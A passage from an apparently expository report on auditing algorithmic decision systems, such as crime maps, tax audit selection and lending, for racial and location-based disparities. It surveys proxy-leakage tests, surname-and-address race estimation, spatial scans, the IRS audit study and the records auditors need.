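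Some problems with police and justice software have come to light through investigations. The Dutch justice ministry told the probation service to change or stop using OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, after an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and breached privacy law. The service had used it about 44,000 times a year. Investigators could examine OxRec because the probation service used it openly to assess named people. The AI Act does not require the documentation it demands for high-risk systems when a crime map falls outside that category, so a regulator may not learn that the map's squares have shrunk or that someone has begun copying its scores into files on individuals.

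## Audits for proxies when protected status is not recorded

A regulator who obtains a system's files may find that they don't record anyone's race. An auditor can still check whether the system's inputs reveal race. The auditor can also estimate people's race from their names and addresses, then compare how the system treated each group.

### Guessing race from a system's inputs

In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014) proposed a test that an auditor can run without seeing how a system makes its decisions. The auditor takes the system's inputs for a sample of people, gets their race from another source such as a survey, and trains a model to predict race from the inputs. If no model can do this, the system can't be sorting people by race through those inputs, whatever its formula.

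Feldman and colleagues measure the guesses by their balanced error rate, the average of the two groups' error rates. A perfect model scores 0% and a coin toss scores 50%. Without this averaging, a model could do well in a mostly white city by guessing that everyone is white.

Suppose the minority in the four-area city is Black and the majority is white. A model that knows only people's addresses does best by guessing that everyone in areas 1 and 2 is Black and everyone else is white. It is wrong about 18.8% of Black residents and 29.2% of white residents, so its balanced error rate is 24%. The error rate also sets a limit on the disparity that addresses can produce:

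largest possible gap = 1 − 2 × lowest balanced error rate

Here the limit is 52.1 percentage points, the same as the city's dissimilarity index. The formula works for any set of inputs because any decision can be used as a guess about protected status. If police patrol areas 1 and 2, someone who guesses that everyone in those areas is Black makes the errors above. No decision can have a wider gap, because it would give a better guess, and this guess is already the best possible.

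Feldman and colleagues tie their test to the "80% rule", a rule of thumb from American employment regulators. A hiring process breaks the rule if it selects one group at less than 80% of the rate of another. Suppose an employer hires 40% of Black applicants and just breaks the rule, so it hires slightly more than 50% of white applicants. Someone who guesses that everyone hired is white and everyone rejected is Black will be wrong about 40% of the Black applicants and just under 50% of the white ones. The average of these two rates, called the balanced error rate, is about 45%. If no model can predict race from the employer's inputs with a balanced error rate as low as 45%, then no process that uses only those inputs and hires 40% of Black applicants can break the rule. In general, the threshold is ½ − *β*/8, where *β* is the share of the disadvantaged group that the process selects.

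They tried the test on records of a firefighters' promotion exam, German loan applicants and American incomes. Almost every set of inputs that passed led to decisions that met the 80% rule, and the few exceptions were very close to the threshold.

The 80% rule is a poor standard for police stops, though, because it compares rates of a favourable outcome, which here means not being stopped. In the earlier example, 95% of the city's minority residents and 99.6% of its majority residents were not stopped, so the policing passes easily even though minority residents were 12 times as likely to be stopped. When a burden is rare, an auditor should compare how often each group bears it.

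Feldman and colleagues also devised a way to remove the leak by changing the inputs. They rank people within their group, then give everyone at the same rank the same value, halfway between the groups' original values. Full use of the method on the income data barely reduced a measure of accuracy, from about 74% to 72%. On the German loan data, accuracy fell from 72% to 50%, no better than chance. The method needs values that can be ordered, such as test scores, so it can't be used on postcodes. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), the version in a widely available software toolkit also handles only two groups at a time.

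### A possible leak and an actual one

The leakage test covers every decision that someone could make from the inputs, rather than only the one the system makes. Suppose a map in the four-area city assigns patrols to areas 1 and 4. Addresses predict race as well as before, but the gap, as calculated earlier, is only 10.4 points out of a possible 52.1. A vendor could fairly object if this map failed an audit because its inputs predict race, since almost any map would fail such an audit in a segregated city.

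An auditor with access to the system's scores can run the test on those instead. Guessing race from whether the map marks a person's area gives a balanced error rate of 44.8%, which correctly shows that little information about race reaches the decision. But this version can miss a large disparity in a rare treatment. If a scheme selects 1% of white people and 0.1% of Black people, guessing race from its decisions gives a balanced error rate of 49.6%, although white people are ten times as likely to be selected. *The cost of fairness in classification* (2017) proves more generally that an error rate close to 50% doesn't rule out disparate impact, so the auditor also has to look at each group's selection rate.

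Scores may correlate with protected status for a legitimate reason, such as a difference in burglary rates. The auditor can test this by comparing people who are alike in the legitimate factors, as Goel and colleagues did with stops for weapons in New York. Choosing these factors is difficult. Arrest records, for example, may be biased, so it is better to use factors that the agency's own choices did not affect.

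An auditor can test whether a system uses location directly by changing only the location and running the system again. This test would suit Durham's reoffending tool, which had a postcode among its inputs. If giving a person a different postcode changes the prediction, the tool treats otherwise identical people differently because of where they live. If the prediction stays the same, location may still affect it indirectly through the person's arrest record, which the auditor left unchanged. The test is no use for a crime map, which scores places, so the score is expected to change with the location.

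Some of Feldman's co-authors later studied this indirect influence in a follow-up paper, *Auditing Black-box Models by Obscuring Features* (listed in Haverford College's *Our Research on Algorithmic Fairness*), which examines the model as well as its inputs.

### Estimating race from a surname and an address

Comparing how a system treated different racial groups requires some information about people's race. When race is not recorded, American auditors usually estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues, 2024) calls the de facto standard. The federal consumer finance regulator used BISG in a case over car loans that Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

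BISG combines two census tables, one showing how common each surname is in each racial group and one showing where each group lives. For a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g*, the probability of belonging to race *r* is

P(*r* | *s*, *g*) = P(*g* | *r*) P(*s* | *r*) P(*r*) / Σ P(*g* | *r*′) P(*s* | *r*′) P(*r*′)

P(*g* | *r*) is the share of people of race *r* who live in area *g*, P(*s* | *r*) is the share who have surname *s*, and P(*r*) is the race's share of the population. The denominator sums over every race so that the probabilities add up to 1.

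Suppose 240 people in the four-area city share a surname, 120 of them Black and 120 white. Area 1 is home to 50% of the city's Black residents and 8.3% of its white residents, so we would expect 60 Black people and 10 white people with this surname to live there. The probability that a person with this surname in area 1 is Black is therefore 60/70, or 86%. In area 4, the probability is 14%.

The area 1 figure is higher than the 80% that the address alone would give. Only 40% of the city is Black, so a surname with equal numbers of Black and white holders is some evidence that a person is Black.

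One of BISG's two assumptions is that the census tables describe the people in the auditor's files. This can fail because the census undercounts minorities, its surname tables leave out names with fewer than 100 holders, and people move after it is taken. The people in a police database may also be quite unlike the general population.

The other assumption is that, among people of the same race, surname and address are unrelated. In the example, Black people with the surname must be spread across the city in the same way as other Black residents. The assumption is least plausible for broad racial categories. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) points out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States.

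BISG is better at giving probabilities than at labelling individuals. McCartan and colleagues tested it on a million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The race it rated most likely was correct for 76% to 80% of voters, depending on how precise the address was. About 71% of the voters were white, so guessing that everyone was white would have done nearly as well.

### When weighting by probability works

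The usual next step is to weight each person's outcome by the probabilities. If a man with an 86% chance of being Black is stopped, he counts as 0.86 of a stop of a Black person and 0.14 of a stop of a white person. With *y*ᵢ equal to 1 if police stopped person *i* and 0 otherwise, and *P*ᵢ for that person's probability of being Black, the estimated stop rate for Black people is

Σ *P*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *P*ᵢ

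This gives the right answer if race makes no further difference to the outcome once name and address are known. A pure place-level rule meets that condition, because everyone at an address gets the same treatment. If police patrol area 1, weighting its 1,000 residents by 80% correctly gives 800 Black people with patrols, or 50% of the city's Black residents.

The condition fails once officials treat neighbours differently. In the earlier example, officers in area 1 stopped 80 Black residents and 10 white residents. An auditor who knew only the addresses would count 80% of the 90 stops as stops of Black residents, which gives 72 Black and 18 white. The estimated citywide gap would be 3.75 percentage points instead of 4.6, and the ratio would be 6, the figure for patrol location alone, instead of 12. Weighting by address therefore captures the disparity that comes from place but none of the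 disparity that comes from officials' discretion within a place.

Surnames recover part of what is missing. Suppose 780 of area 1's residents have surnames held mostly by Black people, and 760 of these residents are Black. The other 220 have surnames held mostly by white people, and 40 of them are Black. Officers stop 77 people in the first group and 13 in the second. Weighting by both surname and address then gives a gap of 4.3 points, which is closer to the true gap but still too low.

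Some analysts instead assign each person their most likely race. Treating everyone in area 1 as Black and everyone else as white would give stop rates of 9% for Black people and zero for white people, a gap about twice the true one. In other data this approach understates the gap, so an auditor can't be sure whether the estimate is too large or too small.

### Using surnames to separate neighbours

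McCartan and colleagues replace the assumption about race with one about surnames. They allow officials to treat Black and white neighbours differently, but assume that among people of the same race in the same place, surname makes no difference. If so, the two sets of surnames in area 1 must have the same stop rates for each race, *p* for Black residents and *q* for white residents:

760*p* + 20*q* = 77

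40*p* + 180*q* = 13

The only solution is *p* = 10% and *q* = 5%, the rates at which officers stopped people. These are the same kind of equations as in ecological inference, with surnames in place of areas. A real city has thousands of surnames, so there are far more equations than unknown rates. McCartan and colleagues therefore fit a statistical model that shares information between places and keeps every rate between 0 and 100%.

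In the North Carolina test, the share of Black voters registered as Democrats was 54.6 percentage points higher than the share of white voters. The estimated gap was 24.1 points with weighting, 32.5 points when each voter was assigned their most likely race, and 48.5 points with the new model. Methods that used only precinct totals had instead overstated much the same gap in that state by 13 points or more.

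The assumption about surnames is reasonable for most street stops, because an officer rarely knows a person's name beforehand. It is unreasonable for an employer who reads names on application forms and may discriminate because of them. Weighting works better there, if the auditor's probabilities use everything the employer saw. McCartan and colleagues say the same of algorithms, since a program that never receives race can respond to it only through its inputs. In practice, an auditor would struggle to find census tables that break down race by every input.

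Surnames can also reflect differences within a racial group. If police treat recent immigrants from one country more harshly than other Asian residents, surnames common in that country will predict stops even among Asian neighbours. McCartan and colleagues suggest adding a rough surname-based measure of national origin and checking whether the estimate changes.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues improve the estimates by adjusting the census figures with a local sample of people whose race and outcomes are both recorded. Where the sample is small, they rely mainly on the census. A city that recorded race at some of its stops could use the same method for the rest, although a sample from one neighbourhood might be a poor guide to officers' behaviour in another.

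### Bounds in place of a single estimate

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, argue against giving a single estimate of disparity. An auditor typically has one dataset with names, addresses and outcomes, and another with names, addresses and race, but none with both race and outcomes. Unless names and addresses perfectly predict either race or outcomes, many disparities fit the data, and more data of the same kind won't show which is right. Kallus and colleagues therefore calculate the whole range, in effect applying the Duncan-Davis bounds to each combination of surname and address.

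Based on addresses alone, the 90 people stopped in area 1 could all be Black or all be white, so the citywide gap could be anywhere from 3.8 points against white residents to 5.6 points against Black residents. Surnames narrow that range. Only 20 people in the larger set are white, so at least 57 of the 77 people stopped there must be Black. All 13 people stopped from the smaller set could be white, which leaves a minimum of 57 Black people among the 90 stopped and a gap of between 2.2 and 5.6 points against Black residents. An auditor could conclude that police stopped Black residents more often without assuming anything about how officers behaved.

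Real proxies are often much less informative. Kallus and colleagues tested their method on American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded the applicants' race. The data had no surnames, so they used county and income as proxies. Every range they calculated for the gap in approval rates included both the true gap and zero, so a lender could have argued that there was no disparity.

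These bounds help check overconfident claims. But if regulators accepted only these bounds, many real disparities would go unproven, because an agency could avoid a finding by recording too little about people. Auditors can learn more by adding an assumption that they can test on a sample, as researchers did when they studied American tax audits.

### Race and tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does not record taxpayers' race and says that neither race nor home address affects whom it audits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) studied about 148 million tax returns for 2014 and the roughly 780,000 audits that followed. They estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from first name, surname and census block group.

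Weighting taxpayers by their probability of being Black gave an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. A second estimate, which fitted a straight line to audit rates against that probability, as Goodman's regression does with areas, gave a gap of 1.34 points.

The true gap lies between the two estimates if two patterns hold. First, among taxpayers with the same estimated probability of being Black, the IRS audits those who are Black more often, which makes the weighting estimate too low. Second, within each racial group, the IRS audits people more often if their names and addresses suggest that they are Black, which makes the line too steep. The second pattern could arise because Black Americans with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes. Elzayn and colleagues matched about 2.5 million taxpayers to North Carolina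 voter records that include race and found both patterns. They concluded that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others.

Much of the difference came from the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low-paid workers that depends on income and family size.

| Taxpayers | Overall audit rate | Gap by weighting | Gap by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81 points | 1.34 points |
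| EITC claimants | 1.44% | 1.95 points | 2.89 points |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10 points | 0.18 points |

The regression figure may not be an upper limit for people who did not claim the credit, because the true gap among the matched North Carolina taxpayers was slightly larger.

Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the EITC, and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often than other taxpayers, but by the main calculation this explains only about a fifth of the racial disparity in audit rates. Around 70% comes from the IRS auditing Black claimants more often than other claimants. These shares depend on the method of calculation, as does the split between place and discretion in police stops.

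The researchers used nearly 72,000 audits of randomly selected taxpayers to test whether the IRS audited Black claimants more because they underreported more tax. Random selection made the measure of underreporting independent of whom the IRS suspected. Among claimants who had underreported similar amounts, the IRS still audited Black claimants more often.

The most likely cause is that the IRS's main programme for auditing EITC claimants was designed to find people who had claimed too much in credits, often because a child did not meet the rules. When Elzayn and colleagues simulated a programme designed to find the most unpaid tax of any kind, it selected Black claimants less often than others. It instead selected people who had hidden business income, and most of the worst offenders were not Black. Such audits recover more money but also cost more, because the IRS does most EITC audits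 by post and checking a business takes longer.

A rule against using location would not have prevented any of this, since the IRS was not using location. A leakage test on the inputs might have given a warning, but it would not have shown how large the disparity was or that the choice of target caused it.

### The tax agency's response

In May 2023 the IRS commissioner, Daniel Werfel, wrote to the Senate that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings. He repeated that the IRS did not consider race when choosing cases. CBS News quoted him as saying the agency's own initial findings supported the conclusion that it might be auditing Black taxpayers at disproportionate rates. The Washington Times (2023) reported that the IRS was considering doing fewer EITC audits and giving more attention to "broader tax issues".

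In September 2024 the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee (2024) wrote that the IRS had introduced a new system for scoring EITC claims, but that the available data did not show whether it would reduce the racial disparity in audits. *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA), found that the agency had cut EITC audits but still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity.

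If the IRS halved its EITC audits without changing how it selects claimants, the gap in audit rates between Black and other claimants would also halve, but Black claimants would still be about three to four times as likely to be audited. Fewer audits would help, because an audit often freezes a refund that a low-income family needs.

The IRS may also find it hard to tell how many audits are mistaken. If a taxpayer doesn't reply to a letter, the agency generally refuses the credit, so the audit looks like a success even if the family was entitled to the money. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, recommended that the IRS calculate how often audits result in no change, both including and excluding cases where the taxpayer didn't reply. The recommendation was still open in January 2025.

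Outsiders would struggle to repeat the study without the government's help. Elzayn and colleagues included Treasury economists and had access to confidential returns. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counted 126 uses of AI at the IRS, of which 65 were exempt from public reporting because they were too sensitive or still in research and development.

### The privacy objection

Estimating race creates sensitive information about people who may have chosen not to give it. Kallus and colleagues note that some patients are reluctant to tell health insurers their race because they fear discrimination. US law bars lenders from collecting the race of people who apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans. Applicants may see guessing their race from a surname as a way around that protection. The estimates are often wrong about individuals, and if they stayed in a customer's file, someone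 could later use them to discriminate.

The main argument for giving auditors data on race is that withholding it does not keep race out of decisions. The IRS had no data on race and still audited Black taxpayers several times as often as others. McCartan and colleagues describe a dilemma in which the law requires organisations to treat racial groups fairly but prevents them from collecting the data they need to check whether they do.

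An audit also needs much less information than a decision about a person. It requires the rate for each group, so the auditor can delete the individual probabilities after calculating the rates. In the tax study, Treasury economists did the steps that required taxpayers' names and gave the other researchers anonymised results. They matched taxpayers to voter records in a separate, closed environment and left voting history and party membership out of the analysis. Elzayn and colleagues also got similar results when they estimated race from addresses alone, so an auditor may sometimes not need names.

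These safeguards answer the objection well when the auditor is separate from the people making decisions. They are weaker when a police force audits itself, because the officers who choose whom to stop might gain access to a file with an estimated race for every resident. An outside body should hold that file and give the force only the group totals. Where officers already record the perceived race of the people they stop, as California requires, the auditor can use those records instead of guessing race from names.

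## Audits of decisions made by location

An auditor who can't obtain or estimate anyone's race can still check whether a system's decisions differ from place to place. The simplest method needs only a list of decisions and their locations. Newer methods also use the makeup of each area, the places people visit, or an advance statement of how much decisions may fairly vary across a city.

### Scanning a map for unusual areas

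*Auditing for Spatial Fairness* (Sacharidis, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adapts the spatial scan statistic, a method for finding clusters of disease. It counts a system as fair if people inside any region of the map are as likely to get a favourable decision as people outside it.

Suppose a bank approves 600 of 1,000 loan applications in a city, but only 40 of the 100 from one district. The auditor calculates how well a single approval rate of 60% explains all the decisions, then how well two rates explain them, 40% inside the district and 62.2% outside. If the region has *n* applications and *k* approvals, and the city has *N* and *K*, then

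log of the likelihood ratio = *k* ln(*u*/*w*) + (*n* − *k*) ln((1 − *u*)/(1 − *w*)) + (*K* − *k*) ln(*v*/*w*) + (*N* − *n* − *K* + *k*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *w*))

where *u* is the approval rate inside the region, *v* the rate outside and *w* the rate for the whole city. Here the logarithm is about 9.04, so the bank's decisions are roughly 8,400 times as likely under two rates as under one.

The auditor repeats this for every candidate region and keeps the largest ratio. That ratio is hard to interpret by itself, because two rates always fit at least as well as one, and anyone who searches thousands of regions will find a large ratio by chance. The auditor therefore simulates fair cities, in which each application keeps its location and has a 60% chance of approval, and runs the whole search on each one. If two of 999 simulated cities produce a larger ratio than the real one, the real city ranks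 third out of 1,000 and the p-value is 0.003.

Sacharidis and colleagues applied the scan to 206,418 mortgage decisions by Bank of America in 2021. The bank approved 62% overall, but on a grid of 100 by 50 cells, 59 cells had approval rates that chance could not easily explain. The strongest case was in northern California, where the bank approved 84% of almost 8,000 applications.

An older measure, used by Xie and colleagues, averages the variance between areas over many grids. One of the cells it ranked as most suspicious was in Iowa and had only five applications, all of which the bank had refused. When the bank refuses 38% of applications, the chance of five refusals in a row is about 1 in 120, so a grid of thousands of cells could easily contain some. The older measure also scored a deliberately unfair set of decisions as fairer than a random set, because the random decisions were unevenly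 spread and a few sparse cells had extreme rates.

A single grid can hide a badly treated neighbourhood that lies where four cells meet, because each cell contains only a quarter of it, mixed with other people. Auditors therefore use grids with several cell sizes and shift each one sideways and upwards. They have to repeat the search over all the grids in each simulation, or the extra chances of finding a large ratio will produce more false alarms.

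### When a difference has a good reason

Applicants in northern California may simply have had higher incomes. Sacharidis and colleagues present the regions they find as places for an auditor to investigate further, not as proof of discrimination. Saxena and colleagues make the stronger objection that decisions based on location alone aren't unlawful in the United States, so a test that ignores race may not match what discrimination law forbids.

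The scan can also miss discrimination. In the earlier example, police stopped only Black residents in one district and only white residents in the other. Both districts had the same stop rate, so the scan would find nothing.

Scanning patrol hours would tell an auditor little about a crime map, since the map is supposed to send patrols to some places and not others. The auditor would learn more by scanning the results of police searches for areas where officers find nothing unusually often. An auditor could also scan for differences in accuracy. Sacharidis and colleagues trained a model to recognise serious crimes in Los Angeles police data, and it identified 58% of them across the city but only 51% of nearly 3,000 in part of Hollywood. With a crime forecast, though, the auditor would be checking accuracy against police records, which may be skewed by where officers patrolled.

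*Legally-Compliant Spatial Fairness Framework* (Saxena, Mathur and Shahabi, 2025) describes a method meant to allow for legitimate differences between areas. The method looks for pairs of areas that are similar in legitimate factors, which might include income, but different in a protected characteristic such as race. It then uses a modified scan to find pairs with substantially different outcomes. The paper cites a similar comparison by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that drivers in minority neighbourhoods paid more for car insurance than drivers of similar risk in mostly white ones.

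An auditor may find few well-matched pairs of neighbourhoods in a segregated city. Saxena and colleagues cite research in which Black families earning at least $100,000 a year tended to live in neighbourhoods with the same disadvantages as the neighbourhoods of white families earning $30,000 or less. An auditor who matched areas on either income or neighbourhood conditions would therefore be comparing areas that differ on the other.

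Lettich points out that the method needs expert judgement about which areas are similar, and that its developers did not measure how often it detects unfairness. Someone could also deliberately redraw the areas to hide a disparity. Suppose area X has 100 applicants, 80 of them Black, and a bank approves 40. Area Y has a similar income level and 100 applicants, 10 of them Black, and the bank approves 60. The approval rates differ by 20 percentage points. If someone merges X with a neighbouring area where 30 of the 300 applicants are Black and the bank approves 180, the merged area's approval rate is 55%, only five points below Y's. Black applicants make up 27.5% of the merged area's total, so its racial makeup is much closer to Y's than X's was, and the auditor might no longer compare the two.

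### The places a person visits

All these methods assign each person to one place, usually their home. Lettich's 2026 method instead uses a person's activity space, the set of places where they regularly spend time. In one hypothetical example, a lender approves 60% of applicants overall but 40% of those who regularly visit a certain place of worship, discount supermarket and residential block. A scan by home address could miss the gap, because those applicants may live all over the city.

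The auditor starts with location records and identifies stops, defined here as at least ten minutes within about 50 metres. The auditor then places a grid over the city, ranks the cells by the number of days on which a person stopped there, and keeps the top eight. Each combination of these cells that occurs for at least one person defines a group. The auditor compares each group's outcomes with everyone else's, then shuffles the outcomes among people 999 times to see how large a difference chance would produce.

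Lettich tested this on 100,000 simulated people moving around Atlanta for ten days, using 40 grids with cells from 50 metres to a kilometre wide. Each test involved 1,000 sets of decisions that were unfair to people who visited certain places.

| People the system treated unfairly | Tests in which the method detected unfairness | Share of those people it identified | Share of the people it identified who were treated unfairly |
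|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 90.4% | 77.3% | 38.4% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 92.6% | 19.3% |
| 600 | 100% | 97.5% | 13.5% |

The method was good at detecting unfairness but poor at identifying who was affected. When 400 people were treated unfairly, more than four-fifths of the people it identified were not among them. Smaller cells identified people more precisely but missed more of the unfairness. The tests used large injected differences and synthetic movements, so the results may not hold for real data.

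An audit of this kind could suit a system that selects drivers by their routes, like the US Border Patrol's. But an auditor of an ordinary crime map would have to collect records of people's daily movements that the map never used. That is hard to justify if one argument for the map is that it protects privacy.

### A protocol that starts with declarations

Whether a difference between places is legitimate is partly a moral question, and an auditor who answers it after seeing the results can choose the answer that gives a convenient verdict. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, published a six-step protocol that is meant to prevent this:

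1. The regulator declares which people are comparable, by listing the features that may legitimately affect the decision. The auditor will remove the part of each feature that location explains.
2. The regulator declares how much outcomes may vary across the map in a fair system.
3. The auditor estimates where the protected group lives and how the declared features vary by location, without using the outcomes.
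4. The auditor measures the disparity between comparable people, along with its uncertainty.
5. The auditor simulates fair decisions for the same city and checks whether the real disparity is unusually large by comparison.
6. The auditor reports the verdict together with the declarations, the uncertainty and the limits of the conclusion.

The regulator should make the first two decisions with experts and the people affected. Jafta and colleagues contrast flood insurance, where location reflects a physical risk, with lowering someone's credit score for living in a poor neighbourhood. Policing is harder to classify. A high burglary rate is a good reason to patrol a street but a much weaker reason to search a particular person there, so a regulator might need separate declarations for patrols and searches.

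For the second step, the protocol represents legitimate variation as a smooth surface over the city, built from a grid of *r* by *r* points. With *r* = 2, outcomes may change only gradually from one side of the city to the other. Higher values allow differences between smaller areas. If *r* is too low, the auditor will mistake legitimate local differences for discrimination, but if it is too high, the surface can follow the boundaries of minority neighbourhoods closely enough to hide discrimination.

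The disparity measure in the fourth step comes from *B-Fair*, a companion paper. It pairs people with similar features and calculates

disparity = Σ *w*ᵢⱼ |πᵢ − πⱼ| Δᵢⱼ / Σ *w*ᵢⱼ

Here *w*ᵢⱼ measures how similar persons *i* and *j* are, and πᵢ is the probability that a resident of *i*'s location belongs to the protected group. Δᵢⱼ is 1 if only the person in the place with the higher probability gets the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise. Suppose two equally qualified people apply to a bank, the first from a place where 80% of residents are Black and the second from a place where 10% are. If the bank refuses only the first, the pair adds 0.7 times its weight to the numerator. If it refuses only the second, both or neither, the pair adds nothing.

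Even a fair system will score above zero. If each applicant independently has a 20% chance of refusal, there is a 16% chance (0.2 × 0.8) that the bank refuses the first applicant but not the second, so the pair's expected contribution is 0.112 times its weight. If the two places were 50% and 40% Black, the expected contribution would be only 0.016 times its weight. A fair system's score therefore depends on where people live, so a threshold that suits one city may be wrong for another.

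In the fifth step, the auditor deals with this by fitting a model of a fair system to the audited city, using only the declared features and the smooth surface. The auditor then draws new outcomes from the model repeatedly (499 times in the tests) and recalculates the disparity each time. A system fails if its real disparity ranks in roughly the top 5% when compared with the simulated disparities.

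### How often the protocol is right

Jafta and colleagues tested the protocol on simulated cities of 800 people, where they knew which systems were fair. In the main test, outcomes also clustered in some areas for legitimate reasons unrelated to race. Some audits used the true racial makeup of each place and people's true features, while others estimated them, as a real auditor would have to.

| Information and standard used | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems detected |
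|---|---|---|
| True values, ignoring legitimate clustering | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| True values, threshold borrowed from cities without clustering | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True values, calibrated to the audited city | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimated values, borrowed threshold | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimated values, calibrated to the audited city | 3.4% | 22.4% |

The target was to flag 5% of fair systems, but ignoring legitimate clustering tripled that rate, because clusters of bad outcomes sometimes happened to overlap with places where the protected group lived. A borrowed threshold also failed, because this overlap varied from city to city. For example, the borrowed threshold of 0.0441 gave the wrong verdict in two simulated cities. In one, it flagged a fair system that scored 0.0468, below the city's own threshold of 0.0508. In the other, it cleared an unfair system that scored 0.0405, above the city's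 own threshold of 0.0396. Jafta and colleagues chose these two cities to illustrate the problem, so the examples don't show how often it happens.

Local calibration reduces the false alarms, but the audit a regulator could run detects only 22.4% of unfair systems. Suppose half of 1,000 systems are unfair. The audit would flag 112 unfair systems and 17 fair ones, so a flag would be fairly strong evidence of unfairness. But it would pass 388 unfair systems and 483 fair ones. A pass would be very weak evidence of fairness, because about 45% of the systems that passed would be unfair, compared with 50% before the audit. If only a tenth of the systems were unfair, most flags would be wrong, because the audit would flag about 31 fair systems for every 22 unfair ones.

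The declaration in the second step makes a large difference to these rates. The next table is for audits that used the true values.

| Points along each side of the surface (*r*) | Fair systems flagged | Unfair systems detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 55.0% |
| 3 | 4.4% | 46.6% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 3.2% | 14.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 11.0% |

A vendor who could choose *r* after seeing the outcomes would pick 6 and probably pass. Jafta and colleagues recommend recording the choice in a time-stamped plan, as medical researchers do before a clinical trial, and reporting the verdicts for slightly coarser and finer surfaces. Their measure has no district boundaries to redraw, but its verdict still depends on scale through the choice of *r*.

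More data doesn't remove the need for judgement, because a larger sample can lead an audit to flag more fair systems. With *r* = 3, the share of fair systems flagged rose from 5.0% in cities of 400 people to 10.2% in cities of 1,600. The smooth surface is only an approximation, and a larger sample makes that easier to detect. An audit of police stops might cover far more than 1,600 people, so a regulator would first need to test the declared surface on simulated data of the same size.

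The protocol also leaves out how officers use their discretion within a place. Two comparable people in the same place have the same value of π, so they add nothing to the measured disparity even if officers search the Black person and ignore the white one. Jafta and colleagues did not simulate this kind of discrimination. To detect it, an auditor of a police map would need to make a separate comparison between neighbours, using their recorded or estimated race.

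### The records an auditor needs

American law requires lenders to disclose data on mortgage applications, so Sacharidis and colleagues could examine Bank of America's decisions. Reporters could examine PredPol's forecasts only because of a security lapse. An auditor of a place-based police system needs five kinds of records, and the law requires police to keep only some of them.

| Record | What it allows an auditor to check | Legal duty to keep it |
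|---|---|---|
| Scores for every area, including those the system did not select, with dates and software versions | Whether the system favours some areas, and whether an update changed this | None under the AI Act if the crime map is not high-risk |
| Boundaries and every change to them | Whether a disparity fell only because someone redrew the map | None under the AI Act if the crime map is not high-risk |
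| Actual patrols, with times and locations | Whether officers followed the map, and how long they stayed | No specific duty in the AI Act |
| Stops and searches, with the place, reason, result and person's race | How officers treated people within each area | Yes in California, and for searches in England and Wales |
| Later uses of the scores | Whether anyone used an area's score against a person | Partly, under EU law on police data |

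The AI Act will require automatic logs for high-risk systems, but not for ordinary crime maps if the draft guidelines stand. Users must generally keep the logs for at least six months, which is short for an audit. Saxena and colleagues recommend repeating audits as neighbourhoods change, which would require data on scores and boundaries from several years.

The EU directive on police data requires forces to log when someone consults, alters, combines or discloses personal data in an automated system. If an officer copies an area's score into a resident's file, the log should show that the file changed, but not necessarily where the score came from. The directive doesn't require a log when an officer looks at a map that contains no personal data.

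Police may keep patrol and dispatch logs for reasons other than auditing, such as investigating complaints or preserving evidence, but an auditor can't rely on these logs being complete. In Plainfield, New Jersey, for example, the records of officers' responses to PredPol were patchy.

California's rules on stops are the most useful of these duties because they require officers to report the time, place, reason and result of each stop and the person's perceived race. Officers don't have to report whether they were there because of a forecast. If the force also kept its old forecast scores and boundaries, an auditor could work out which stops took place in a marked area. Patrol logs would then help to distinguish officers who went there because of the forecast from those answering a call.

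Laws that require audits don't necessarily fill these gaps. New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using an automated hiring tool unless it has had an independent bias audit in the previous year and a summary of the results is public. The law doesn't cover police maps, and Jafta and colleagues note that such laws give little guidance on how to judge the evidence. A similar law for policing would need to specify which records police must keep, as well as require an audit, because an auditor can't reconstruct past patrols from a current map.
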